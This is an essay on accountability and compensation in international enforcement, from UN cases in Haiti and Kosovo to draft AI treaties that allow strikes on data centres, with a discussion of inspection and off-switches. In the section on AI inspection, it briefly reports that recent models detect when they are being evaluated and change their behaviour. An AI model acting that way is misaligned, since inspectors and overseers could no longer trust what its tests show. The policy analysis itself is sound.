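In December 2016 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to the Haitian people for the UN's role in the cholera outbreak. He accepted moral but not legal responsibility, and announced a plan costing $400 million. UN News' *‘We have to do the right thing,’ deputy UN chief says* explains that about half would go to fighting cholera and half to the people and communities hit hardest. The plan depended entirely on voluntary contributions. Diplomats said at the time that the United States and other powers had opposed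 using compulsory dues to fund it.

By June 2017 the UN's Haiti cholera fund had raised $2.7 million, according to the Jamaica Observer's *UN seeks funds urgently for Haiti’s cholera* (2017). Medical Xpress' *UN Haiti cholera fund fails to draw pledges* (2017) quoted David Nabarro, who led the appeal, as saying he had "never found it so hard to raise money for an issue". By the end of 2025 donors had contributed $21.9 million, or 5.5% of the target, and the fund had 56 cents left, according to the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). Donors gave nothing in 2025. The American aid agency had given $10 million, Nepal $5,237, and Belize, Grenada and Palau $79 each.

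Some governments gave money for cholera outside the fund, so these figures understate what Haiti received. But the fund paid UN agencies to run projects and did not compensate bereaved families individually.

### Kosovo's advisory panel

In Kosovo, the UN let independent lawyers judge its conduct. From 1999 it governed there through a mission, UNMIK, which ran the police and courts. UNMIK's staff had immunity from arrest. In 2006, under pressure from the Council of Europe and others, UNMIK created a Human Rights Advisory Panel to hear complaints against itself. The panel could make recommendations but not issue orders.

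In its final report, the Human Rights Advisory Panel (2016) said it had received 527 complaints and found violations in 335 opinions. In 233 of those opinions, the violation was that UNMIK's police had failed to investigate a disappearance or killing properly. The panel repeatedly recommended compensation, but no complainant received any through the panel's work. UNMIK said the 1998 rules let it pay only for material loss or physical harm. It sent relatives a form letter of regret and asked the European Union's mission to continue the investigations, but this produced no results.

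That explanation does not cover the worst case, in which UNMIK housed Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian families in lead-contaminated camps near a smelter after the war. Some stayed for more than ten years. The panel found that UNMIK had irreversibly damaged the health of children who grew up there. Lead poisoning is physical harm, so the 1998 rules did not forbid payment, though their deadlines and cap might have limited it.

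In 2017 the UN expressed regret and announced a trust fund of about $5 million for community projects. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2017) objected that these projects would not specifically benefit the people who had been poisoned. Almost two years later no member state had contributed, according to UN News' *UN must provide redress for minorities placed in toxic Kosovo camps* (2019). The fund was still "largely unfunded" in 2024, campaigners wrote in an open letter on the website of the Society for Threatened Peoples, a German human rights group. The group's *Roma in Kosovo* (2025) reported in April that the UN had not responded to calls for compensation.

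UNMIK also interfered with the panel's work. The panel planned a public hearing on a 2007 demonstration at which UNMIK police had shot and killed two men. The head of UNMIK opposed the hearing, and it never took place. In October 2009 he issued new rules that barred complaints after March 2010 and made claimants finish the UN's own claims process first. The panel had to drop the case, reopened it in 2012, and found in 2015 that the police had used excessive force. Investigators had wanted to question eleven Romanian officers, but the officers left Kosovo within weeks of the shooting.

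In response to the final report, UNMIK said the panel had been advisory and had worked in a challenging context. Both points are true, and the UN had arrived in a place with no functioning police or courts. The panel accepted that such difficulties were relevant, but not that they lowered the standard. It advises designers to make a panel's opinions binding, have UN headquarters rather than the mission create it, and write it into the mandate from the start. Such a panel should also cover soldiers, since the Kosovo panel could not examine KFOR, which had done much of the early policing.

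### People and firms on the wrong list

Enforcement can ruin people without violence. Security Council committees list people and firms whose money every state must freeze. In October 2001, one committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on the al-Qaeda list without giving him a hearing or showing him the evidence, and the European Union froze his assets. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU measure against him. It held that European law carrying out the Security Council's decision must still respect his right to be heard and to have a court review the case, but it did not review the decision itself.

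The EU gave Kadi a short summary of the reasons and kept his money frozen. In 2013 the court ruled for him again. It held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has enough evidence behind it, and found that none did. The UN had removed him from its list in 2012, eleven years after adding him.

The first ruling meant that governments might have to disobey either the Council or their own courts. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, who gathers information, talks to the listed person and reports to the committee. Since 2011 the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the Council. The Ombudsperson is not a court and cannot force a government to share secret evidence, but this voting rule gives an innocent person a real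 chance of getting off the list.

Firms listed under weapons-technology sanctions cannot take their case to the Ombudsperson, who handles only the list for Islamic State and al-Qaeda. A firm on the North Korea or Iran list has to apply to a "focal point" in the UN Secretariat. Since 2024 the focal point has been able to gather information and talk to applicants, but removal still needs the committee's consensus, so one government on the committee can keep a name on the list indefinitely. A firm wrongly placed on the Iran list, which was restored in 2025, is in a worse position, because the dispute over that list's committee leaves no working body to approve its removal.

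Regional courts offer a partial remedy for sanctions that the EU imposes on its own authority. Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian firm that the EU had accused without evidence of equipping the Fordow enrichment plant, won €50,000 in damages in 2014 after asking for more than €7 million. A technology treaty should give everyone on its lists access to the Ombudsperson's procedure and set up a fund to compensate for mistakes.

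### The case for immunity

Immunity has serious defenders. Without it, a government that has just lost a weapons plant could have its judges seize the force's bank accounts or arrest its commander. Courts in friendly countries may also turn against the force. In April 2025 the US Justice Department reversed its position and told a New York court that UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, was not immune from a suit by Israeli victims of the October 2023 attacks. In October 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that Israel must respect the UN's immunities, including UNRWA's. If every national court could decide what the UN owed, an operation's opponents could stop it with lawsuits.

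Immunity also makes countries more willing to contribute troops. Nepal could not have paid $400 million, and few poor countries would lend soldiers if one infected soldier might bankrupt the country. Soldiers who feared a lawsuit might also hesitate to protect someone when they should.

These are good reasons to keep the watchman's claim out of a hostile court, but not to leave him unpaid. In Haiti and Kosovo, the UN kept its immunity and offered charity instead of a claims process, so governments could decline to contribute.

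### Compensation without lifting immunity

A claims commission outside the force's command could hear the watchman's claim without exposing anyone in the force to a hostile judge. Such a commission can handle mass claims if it has the money. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Compensation Commission paid $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants. Most individuals received fixed sums and needed little evidence. The money came from a share of Iraq's oil revenue, which Iraq, as a defeated state, had no choice but to give up. An enforcement force would have to set aside its own money before it had harmed anyone.

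Private insurance could cover road accidents and perhaps disease, but insurers usually exclude war, so member states would need to pay into a pool or an escrow account to cover harm from raids. The deposit that Buchanan and Keohane proposed could cover harm from preventive attacks.

Joint liability would make the organisation and the sending state each responsible for paying the victim full compensation, and let them divide the cost afterwards. The victim would no longer have to prove which of them was in control, and a government would gain less by staying out of decisions. To keep poor countries willing to send troops, the treaty could cap their share of the cost unless their soldiers had broken orders.

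A treaty could also make immunity conditional. If the commission had not decided a claim within a year, the organisation would have to waive its immunity before a named court in a neutral country. The American judges refused to read such a condition into the 1946 Convention, but the drafters of a new treaty could include one. The treaty could require a sending state to prosecute crimes by members of its contingent or publish its reasons for not doing so. A state that did neither would lose its payments for the contingent.

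### How a claims pool would have worked in Haiti

The UN mission in Haiti began in 2004 and cost roughly $500 million a year before the cholera outbreak. Suppose member states had added 4% to its budget, or $20 million a year, for a claims pool. After six years, the pool would have held $120 million. Suppose they had also agreed in advance to pay up to $280 million more through compulsory dues if a disaster emptied the pool. Finally, suppose an independent commission had paid $10,000 for each death and divided the rest equally among the people who had fallen ill.

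| | Actual trust fund | Pool alone | Pool and extra dues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $21.9 million | $120 million | $400 million |
| Source | Gifts after the harm | Levy before the harm | Levy, then compulsory dues |
| For each of 9,000 deaths | No individual payment | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| For each of 800,000 illnesses | No individual payment | $37.50 | $387.50 |

The pool alone could have covered the $90 million in payments for the deaths. The remaining $30 million would not have covered even the checking of 800,000 illness claims, which would cost $40 million at just $50 each. With only the pool, the commission should have spent the remainder on clean water, but the extra dues would have let it pay sick people a modest sum.

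The dues would not have been a great burden. The total of $280 million was less than 4% of the UN's annual peacekeeping spending at the time, and the American share, at about 27%, would have been about $76 million. But members often pay late, so the pool would have needed the right to borrow against unpaid dues. The UN would also have had to let the commission decide where the cholera came from, instead of avoiding the question for almost six years.

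The levy could also have made an outbreak less likely. If the rate had been 3% for a mission that treated its sewage properly and 4% for one that did not, proper treatment would have saved the Haiti mission $5 million a year.

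## Testing the proposals for armed enforcement of AI limits

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system may be. Several writers have drafted rules for such limits, and some drafts would let states enforce the limits by sabotage, seizure or air strikes. No government has adopted these drafts, but two are detailed enough to examine at each step of enforcement, from inspecting a site to compensating victims.

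### Why some writers want force

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs happen to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom thinks many cities would have been destroyed if anyone could have built a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. It was luck that physics prevented this, so the next invention could be worse.

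Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing grave crimes, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

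The general remedy would be extremely effective policing inside every country and a global authority that could compel governments. Bostrom mentions that this authority might keep nuclear weapons in case a state tried to rebuild its own. He compares a country that refused to monitor its citizens closely enough, even to protect their privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim it is true or give an overall verdict on the remedy. He warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. People might also see such a distant institution as less legitimate. His argument is a reason to build the capacity for enforcement, but it does not settle who should control that capacity.

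In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like today's. A ban would therefore have to cover countries that reject it. In an online supplement, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they predict that governments that understood the danger would keep to a ban for their own survival. If a country pressed ahead anyway, Yudkowsky and Soares would accept limited military action, and even war if that country chose to escalate. They cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent.

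The strikes on Iran are a discouraging precedent. They wrecked its enrichment plants, but inspectors then lost track of its uranium, and computer files are easier to hide than uranium cylinders.

The strongest fear about force is escalation. The United States and China, which lead in AI, both have nuclear weapons, and either might treat an attack on its data centres as the start of a war. Governments also disagree about the danger of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) reports that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, but that estimates differ. A government that thought the risk was negligible would see a raid on its laboratories as aggression.

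### Two draft treaties

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Its drafters offer it as an illustration and state that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law. Scher and his colleagues work on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their November 2025 agreement reuses much of the book's text but changes who is in charge. They argued for it again in a conference version published in July 2026 (Scher and colleagues, 2026), and they accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

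Both drafts measure AI training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. They ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any run above 10^23 FLOP that further trains an existing model. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need a report and approval. Every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. The drafts also restrict research that would make AI training more efficient.

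### What Article XII permits

The two drafts have almost identical rules on force. Under Article XII, a member state may take a "Protective Action" if there is "credible evidence" that anyone is developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits, or intends to do so imminently. The target can be in a member state, a state that never joined, or one that has left.

The attacking state may sabotage computers, seize chips, bomb AI hardware or disable facilities that directly support AI development. Its action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. It must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". It may not use the action to take territory or resources, overthrow a government, or occupy land permanently. It must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical,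 subject to mission requirements".

When the action begins, or as soon as security permits, the attacker must publish a statement that explains the action's purpose, identifies the targets, sets the conditions for stopping and promises to stop once they are met. The attacker must stop if the treaty organisation certifies that the forbidden work has ceased, if the target verifiably gives up or destroys the hardware, or if the attacker decides the threat has passed.

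Other members promise not to retaliate or impose sanctions over a "measured" Protective Action. The treaty's Executive Council reviews every action afterwards. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can call for sanctions, impose extra monitoring or make the attacker give up AI hardware.

Some of these proposals improve on existing practice. The Libya mandate did not specify which objects NATO could attack or require it to announce when it would stop. No international body automatically reviews a claim of self-defence. The proposed ban on regime change would also have ruled out the argument that NATO had to keep bombing while Gaddafi held power.

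But the definitions make the article much broader than it first appears. Unauthorised training above the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, so an attacker would not have to prove intent. Inspectors need some rule of this kind, because intent is hard to prove and the same computers can train a medical model or a dangerous one. But if the rule also justifies bombing, a laboratory that exceeded the limits through a counting error could be attacked for trying to build superintelligence.

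The exception for time-sensitive situations is also very wide, because the drafters justify the whole article by the speed of AI development. An attacker could delay the required public statement about a covert cyberattack for years by maintaining that security did not yet permit one.

### The drafts at each step of enforcement

| Step | Book's draft | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a suspected site | Majority of a 15-seat council | Agreement of the United States and China |
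| Finding a violation | Majority of the council | Agreement of the United States and China |
| Authorising force | No vote; any member may act | No vote; any member may act |
| Commanding the force | The attacking state | The attacking state |
| Reviewing the attack | Majority of the council, which reports to all members | Agreement of the United States and China |
| Compensating victims | No provision | No provision |

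Under both drafts, a state needs other governments' approval to inspect a building but not to bomb it. The inspected state must grant access within 24 hours, compared with about five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, the inspectors also need its approval, and it can face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the council changes the limit. A government that could not get the votes for an inspection might conclude that an air strike was simpler. The drafts should instead let one state trigger an inspection and require a vote for a strike.

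The book's council would have five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected members. No member would have a veto, and a quorum would be two thirds, or ten members. Article III requires "a majority" for an inspection or a finding but does not specify whether that means a majority of all 15 members, which is eight votes, or of those present. If it means those present, as few as six governments could declare a violation, or clear a state that had just bombed another. Changing the FLOP limits requires only a majority of members "present and voting", which usually excludes abstentions, so even fewer governments could redefine what counts as a violation.

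The drafters could fix this by writing "eight votes" into the text. The book's draft also lets an attacker with a seat vote on its own attack. To prevent this, the drafters should copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that keeps both accuser and accused from voting on a challenge inspection.

That problem is much worse in MIRI's draft. Its council starts with two members, the United States and China, and needs consensus for every proactive decision. China could therefore block a finding that it had broken the limits, and the United States could block a finding that one of its strikes was unjustified. Together, they could discipline anyone else. Scher and colleagues write that their council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but no member of that board has a veto. They model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no single member can block an inspection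 under that convention.

Other countries would have little say. The two powers can amend the treaty for everyone, and inspectors from both must approve in writing any training run above 10^22 FLOP, wherever it takes place. The treaty's technical staff must pass everything they learn to both governments, unfiltered, so a French or Indian company would have good reason to fear for its trade secrets. UNMOVIC adopted the opposite rule after American intelligence used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq.

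Giving votes only to the United States and China, as MIRI's draft does, has practical advantages, but an agreement between two governments does not give them a right to rule other countries. An AI treaty would achieve almost nothing without both countries, neither would let a majority of smaller states judge it, and two members can decide faster than fifteen. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946 partly because it expected to be outvoted, and MIRI's draft removes that objection. The draft would probably be easier to negotiate than the book's version. However, Buchanan and Keohane look for the continuing consent of democracies, and the United States would be the only democracy with a vote.

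### How much evidence a strike needs

Neither draft defines "credible evidence" or specifies who must assess it before an attack, so in practice the attacking state decides. Its defenders may argue that even weak evidence is enough if human extinction is at stake.

The cost-benefit rule used earlier for suspected weapons sites can be used to test this. Suppose a strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centre has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a war that kills a billion people. The expected toll is a million deaths, whether or not the site is breaking the limits. The strike is worthwhile only if the probability that the site is breaking them, multiplied by the deaths the strike would prevent if it is, is greater than a million.

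| If the site is guilty and nobody strikes it | Expected deaths a strike prevents | Guilt must be more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| It will certainly kill all 8 billion people | 8 billion | 0.0125% |
| It has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so | 8 million | 12.5% |
| The same, but cutting off its power would remove 90% of the danger | 800,000 | No strike is worthwhile |

On the first assumption, a rumour would be enough to justify a strike. On the second, one failed test that left a 15% chance of guilt would justify a strike, even though 85% of such strikes would hit innocent sites. On the third, even certainty of guilt would not justify one, because a safer measure would achieve most of what a strike would. People who disagree about how much evidence a strike requires are therefore largely disagreeing about how dangerous a single training run is and whether a gentler measure would stop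 it.

Article XII lets every member answer those questions for itself, so the most frightened government can act for all the others. Suppose that 20 members are able to strike, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it must. If they err independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 64%. Requiring three members to reach that conclusion independently before any strike would reduce the chance of a mistaken strike to about 8%.

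### Civilians, outsiders and states that leave

Article XII protects civilians only "subject to mission requirements". This resembles the UN's exception for "operational necessity", which excludes most deliberate damage from compensation. Neither draft provides any compensation, so a night watchman hurt in a mistaken strike on a data centre would probably be worse off than one hurt by a UN force, because the UN has local claims boards.

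Scher and colleagues expect that states can shut down data centres without much harm to people nearby. They note that many data centres are close to cities, but do not require monitored ones to be elsewhere. Their draft asks members to keep AI chips apart from other computers where possible, which would reduce the risk that an attack on a forbidden model also destroys a hospital's records. But an attacker might argue that a power station "directly" enables AI development, even if it also supplies a town. The treaty should list power stations, water systems and shared networks as forbidden targets.

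The drafts do not list people as targets, but they allow force over violations of the research rules, and forbidden research may need only a few people and ordinary computers. Article XII should expressly forbid killing or abducting researchers. Otherwise, a state that found no hardware to destroy might target the scientists instead.

Non-members are in a still weaker position. Both drafts deny them AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence. Only a member can formally complain about the misuse of a Protective Action, so a non-member would have to persuade a member to complain on its behalf. Article XII invokes the right of self-defence, but members cannot make training a model an armed attack simply by agreeing that it is one. A strike on a non-member without its consent would still need the Security Council's authorisation.

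A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or destroy its monitored chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. It remains a possible target after it leaves. These terms would prevent a repeat of North Korea's departure from the NPT, but a government that joined because it trusted the limits could not easily leave if they turned out to be unfair.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, prefers four months' notice of withdrawal, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. He worries that a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up, and that members would need to leave in time to stay ahead. That danger is real, but four months gives inspectors little time to check what a departing state has kept. In such an emergency, the council could instead relax the limits for all members.

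Both drafts have unlimited duration. Finke would start with a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for relaxing the limits. A fixed period suits permission to use force better than it suits monitoring. If the members cannot agree on renewal, the right to strike should lapse, but the inspectors should stay.

### What the drafters reply

Scher and colleagues anticipate some of these criticisms. They argue that no agreement can prevent a state from defending itself as it thinks necessary, so leaving force out of the text would not rule out its use. They also argue that explicit rules make deterrence clearer and allow the treaty to limit what attackers do. The book's drafters similarly want every government to know in advance that force will follow a violation, so that no government makes force necessary by miscalculating.

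They are right that leaving attacks out of the treaty would not restrain the United States or China. But Article XII both recognises that states may attack and reduces the consequences for those that do, by obliging other members not to retaliate or impose sanctions. The treaty could offer that protection only to states that had won a council vote beforehand or, in a true emergency, submitted to an independent review afterwards. States that acted alone could still attack, but would face the usual consequences.

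The drafters also argue that AI moves too fast for ordinary diplomacy. An accused member must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The drafters hope this is quick enough for others to wait for a ruling, which can be checked using their own assumptions about chips.

| Number of H100 chips | Time to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit | How easy the site is to find |
|---|---|---|
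| 16 | 2 years | Exempt from declaration |
| 100 | 4 months | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

These times assume that the chips work as efficiently in large groups as in small ones. A very large data centre could break the limit before the council had scheduled a meeting, but it would be hard to hide and would already have monitors inside who could disconnect the power. A site small enough to escape notice would usually take weeks or months to break the limit, which is long enough for the council to vote.

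Crossing the limit would not be an immediate catastrophe. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin of safety, and they report that by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. A breach of such a cautious limit is a good reason for an inspection within hours, but it does not show that there is no time to inspect.

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. Their strongest reply to the charge that the treaty would encourage tyranny is that without one, between one and ten people at a private company might come to control a superintelligence, with very little public oversight. If so, an imperfect treaty could still be the better choice by the test of comparative benefit. But this doesn't show that the treaty needs a unilateral right to strike,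 since most of its benefit comes from the limits and the monitoring.

### Sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that threats of force will emerge even without a signed agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, which they compare to the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that sought dominance through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes possible methods, from covert operations that spoil training runs to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Hendrycks and his co-authors combine deterrence with controls to keep advanced AI from terrorists and other rogue actors.

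The reasoning is plausible. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers might invent weapons that make its rivals' nuclear forces useless. No great power would wait for that to happen, and sabotaging a training run is far less dangerous than launching a missile attack. The threat of sabotage might persuade governments to slow down and negotiate.

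MAIM's analogy with nuclear deterrence is weaker than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it must act before the feared event, based on its own estimate of how far a rival's secret project has progressed. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the theory as depending on whether states can detect and deter attempts to build superintelligence. AI Frontiers discusses objections that sabotage could be destabilising and that states might not agree on red lines. Both objections are serious, because progress in AI is gradual and a rival that expected sabotage would have a reason to disperse its computers, bury them or move faster.

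MAIM has almost no accountability mechanisms to assess. No inspector gathers shared evidence, no council decides whether it shows a violation, and nobody reviews the damage. Secrecy makes cyber sabotage less likely to provoke a war, but it also prevents the owner of a wrecked data centre from learning whom to sue. The two draft treaties are better because they at least require a published reason and a review. A state that adopted MAIM could improve on it without a treaty by announcing its red lines, promising never to attack shared civilian systems, and depositing money to pay for mistakes.

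### Off-switches and the MSADS proposal

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), proposed in 2026, is meant to make enforcement effective without letting any one government or institution dominate. A new international organisation would gather most of the computing power for frontier AI into a few monitored sites. It could respond to violations by restricting access first to its best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power in general. Each harsher step would need more votes.

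The proposal also guards against the organisation itself. Its leaders would serve fixed terms, a parliament could dismiss the executive, and the organisation could use advanced AI only for limited purposes. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could remotely switch off computers at a dangerous site. If everything else failed, individual states could bomb the sites, which would be far from cities.

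The low 30% voting threshold for the off-switch is defensible because switching a computer back on is much easier than rebuilding it. The threshold is also close to the 27% of council members who can stop the rest from blocking a chemical weapons inspection. But 30% of members could also use the switch to harm a rival's economy. The organisation should therefore switch a site back on after a few days unless a majority confirms the decision, and should compensate innocent owners for lost business.

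Other parts of MSADS are harder to defend. Its last resort is a unilateral strike, which has the same problems as Article XII. It also suggests that states threaten intervention to pressure others into joining, which would weaken the consent on which the organisation's legitimacy depends. Members that joined under threat would start with a grievance, as Iraq did in 1991, though unlike Iraq they would not have invaded another country.

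The off-switch could be less centralised. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters, or require chips to have licences that several countries must renew. Finke also notes proposals for states to hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure. All of this hardware would be hard to secure against tampering or hackers, and Scher and colleagues think reliable on-chip controls might take two to five years to develop. But if the switches worked, a treaty could reserve force for chips that someone had hidden or tampered with.

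### Could an "IAEA for AI" know enough?

Many proposals for AI limits call for an agency like the IAEA. The comparison works fairly well for chips. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. They could also measure power and heat, install cameras, and rerun declared work to see whether they get the same result.

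Nuclear-style inspection works much less well for what AI chips produce than for the chips themselves. IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at Iranian sites years after the work there had ended. A training run leaves no similar residue, and its result is a file that someone can copy in minutes and carry out of the building. If inspectors arrive late, they may find only ordinary chips and wiped disks.

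Inspectors who do obtain the model may still misjudge it. Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to the model and its training logs does not solve this. Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem with a uranium sample, because its enrichment is the same whether or not anyone is testing it. AI inspectors would need evidence that does not depend on the model's answers, such as records of how much computing went into it.

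Training compute has become a less reliable measure of AI capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate a well-known company's training runs, a foreign intelligence agency could easily overestimate a secret one and report a violation that did not occur.

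Efficiency gains also weaken the treaty limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that it falls about sixfold. The banned level of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times the reporting level of 10^22. The computing needed to match a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP would fall below the reporting level in about 4.2 years at the threefold rate, or about 2.6 years at the sixfold rate. Sixteen undeclared H100s could then train such a model in a week.

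The drafters know this, so they restrict research as well as chips. Finke agrees that a limit on computing alone would not stop progress. The council can also lower the FLOP limits, but each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under inspection and produce more false alarms.

Verifying a ban on research would be more intrusive than counting chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which seems manageable, but about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. AI systems also do a growing share of the research, so monitoring researchers may miss much of the work.

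Inspection could still be useful, since Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a secret project would want far more than 16 chips. But these problems mean that an AI inspectorate would often have to report suspicions where the IAEA could report measurements. Its findings could reasonably justify a visit, a pause or a temporary shutdown, though they would seldom be strong enough to justify an attack.

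### What governments have accepted

By early December 2026, governments had accepted much milder measures. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text contains no deadlines or common risk limits. Neither the United States nor China, the two founding members of MIRI's proposed council, signed it.

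Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can propose such a framework, but governments would have to negotiate it and grant any powers it would have.

The European Union has the strongest enforcement powers of the three. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, whereas a state cannot take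 a finding of non-compliance by the IAEA's board to arbitration. The Commission can put pressure on foreign companies because they want European customers, but it has little power over a military laboratory or a company that sells nothing in Europe.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. These measures are domestic and do not provide for enforcement in other countries. A domestic ban would add credibility to an American demand that other countries stop, but it would give the United States no right to enforce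 that demand abroad.
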